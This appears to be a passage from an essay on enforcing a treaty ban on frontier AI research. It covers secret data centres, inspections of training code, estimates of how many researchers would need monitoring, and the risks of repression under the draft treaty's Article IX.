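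Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. Inspectors could still check the code used in large training runs on known computers, so a group that had secretly discovered a better method would struggle to use it at scale without revealing it.

The number of people to watch might be manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI development, and guesses that a criminal ban would cut their efforts to 1–10% of the earlier level. He calls the guess speculative. AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which would make the research harder to detect because anyone can copy the systems. But monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

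Most of these measures go far beyond prepublication review. Under Article IX of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, officials could interview researchers and monitor their jobs and whereabouts, including those who only worked in "adjacent areas" to banned research. These would often include alignment and interpretability researchers. Scher himself warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do similar damage by accident. A researcher who could accept a two-week wait for a paper might well leave the field to avoid being monitored.
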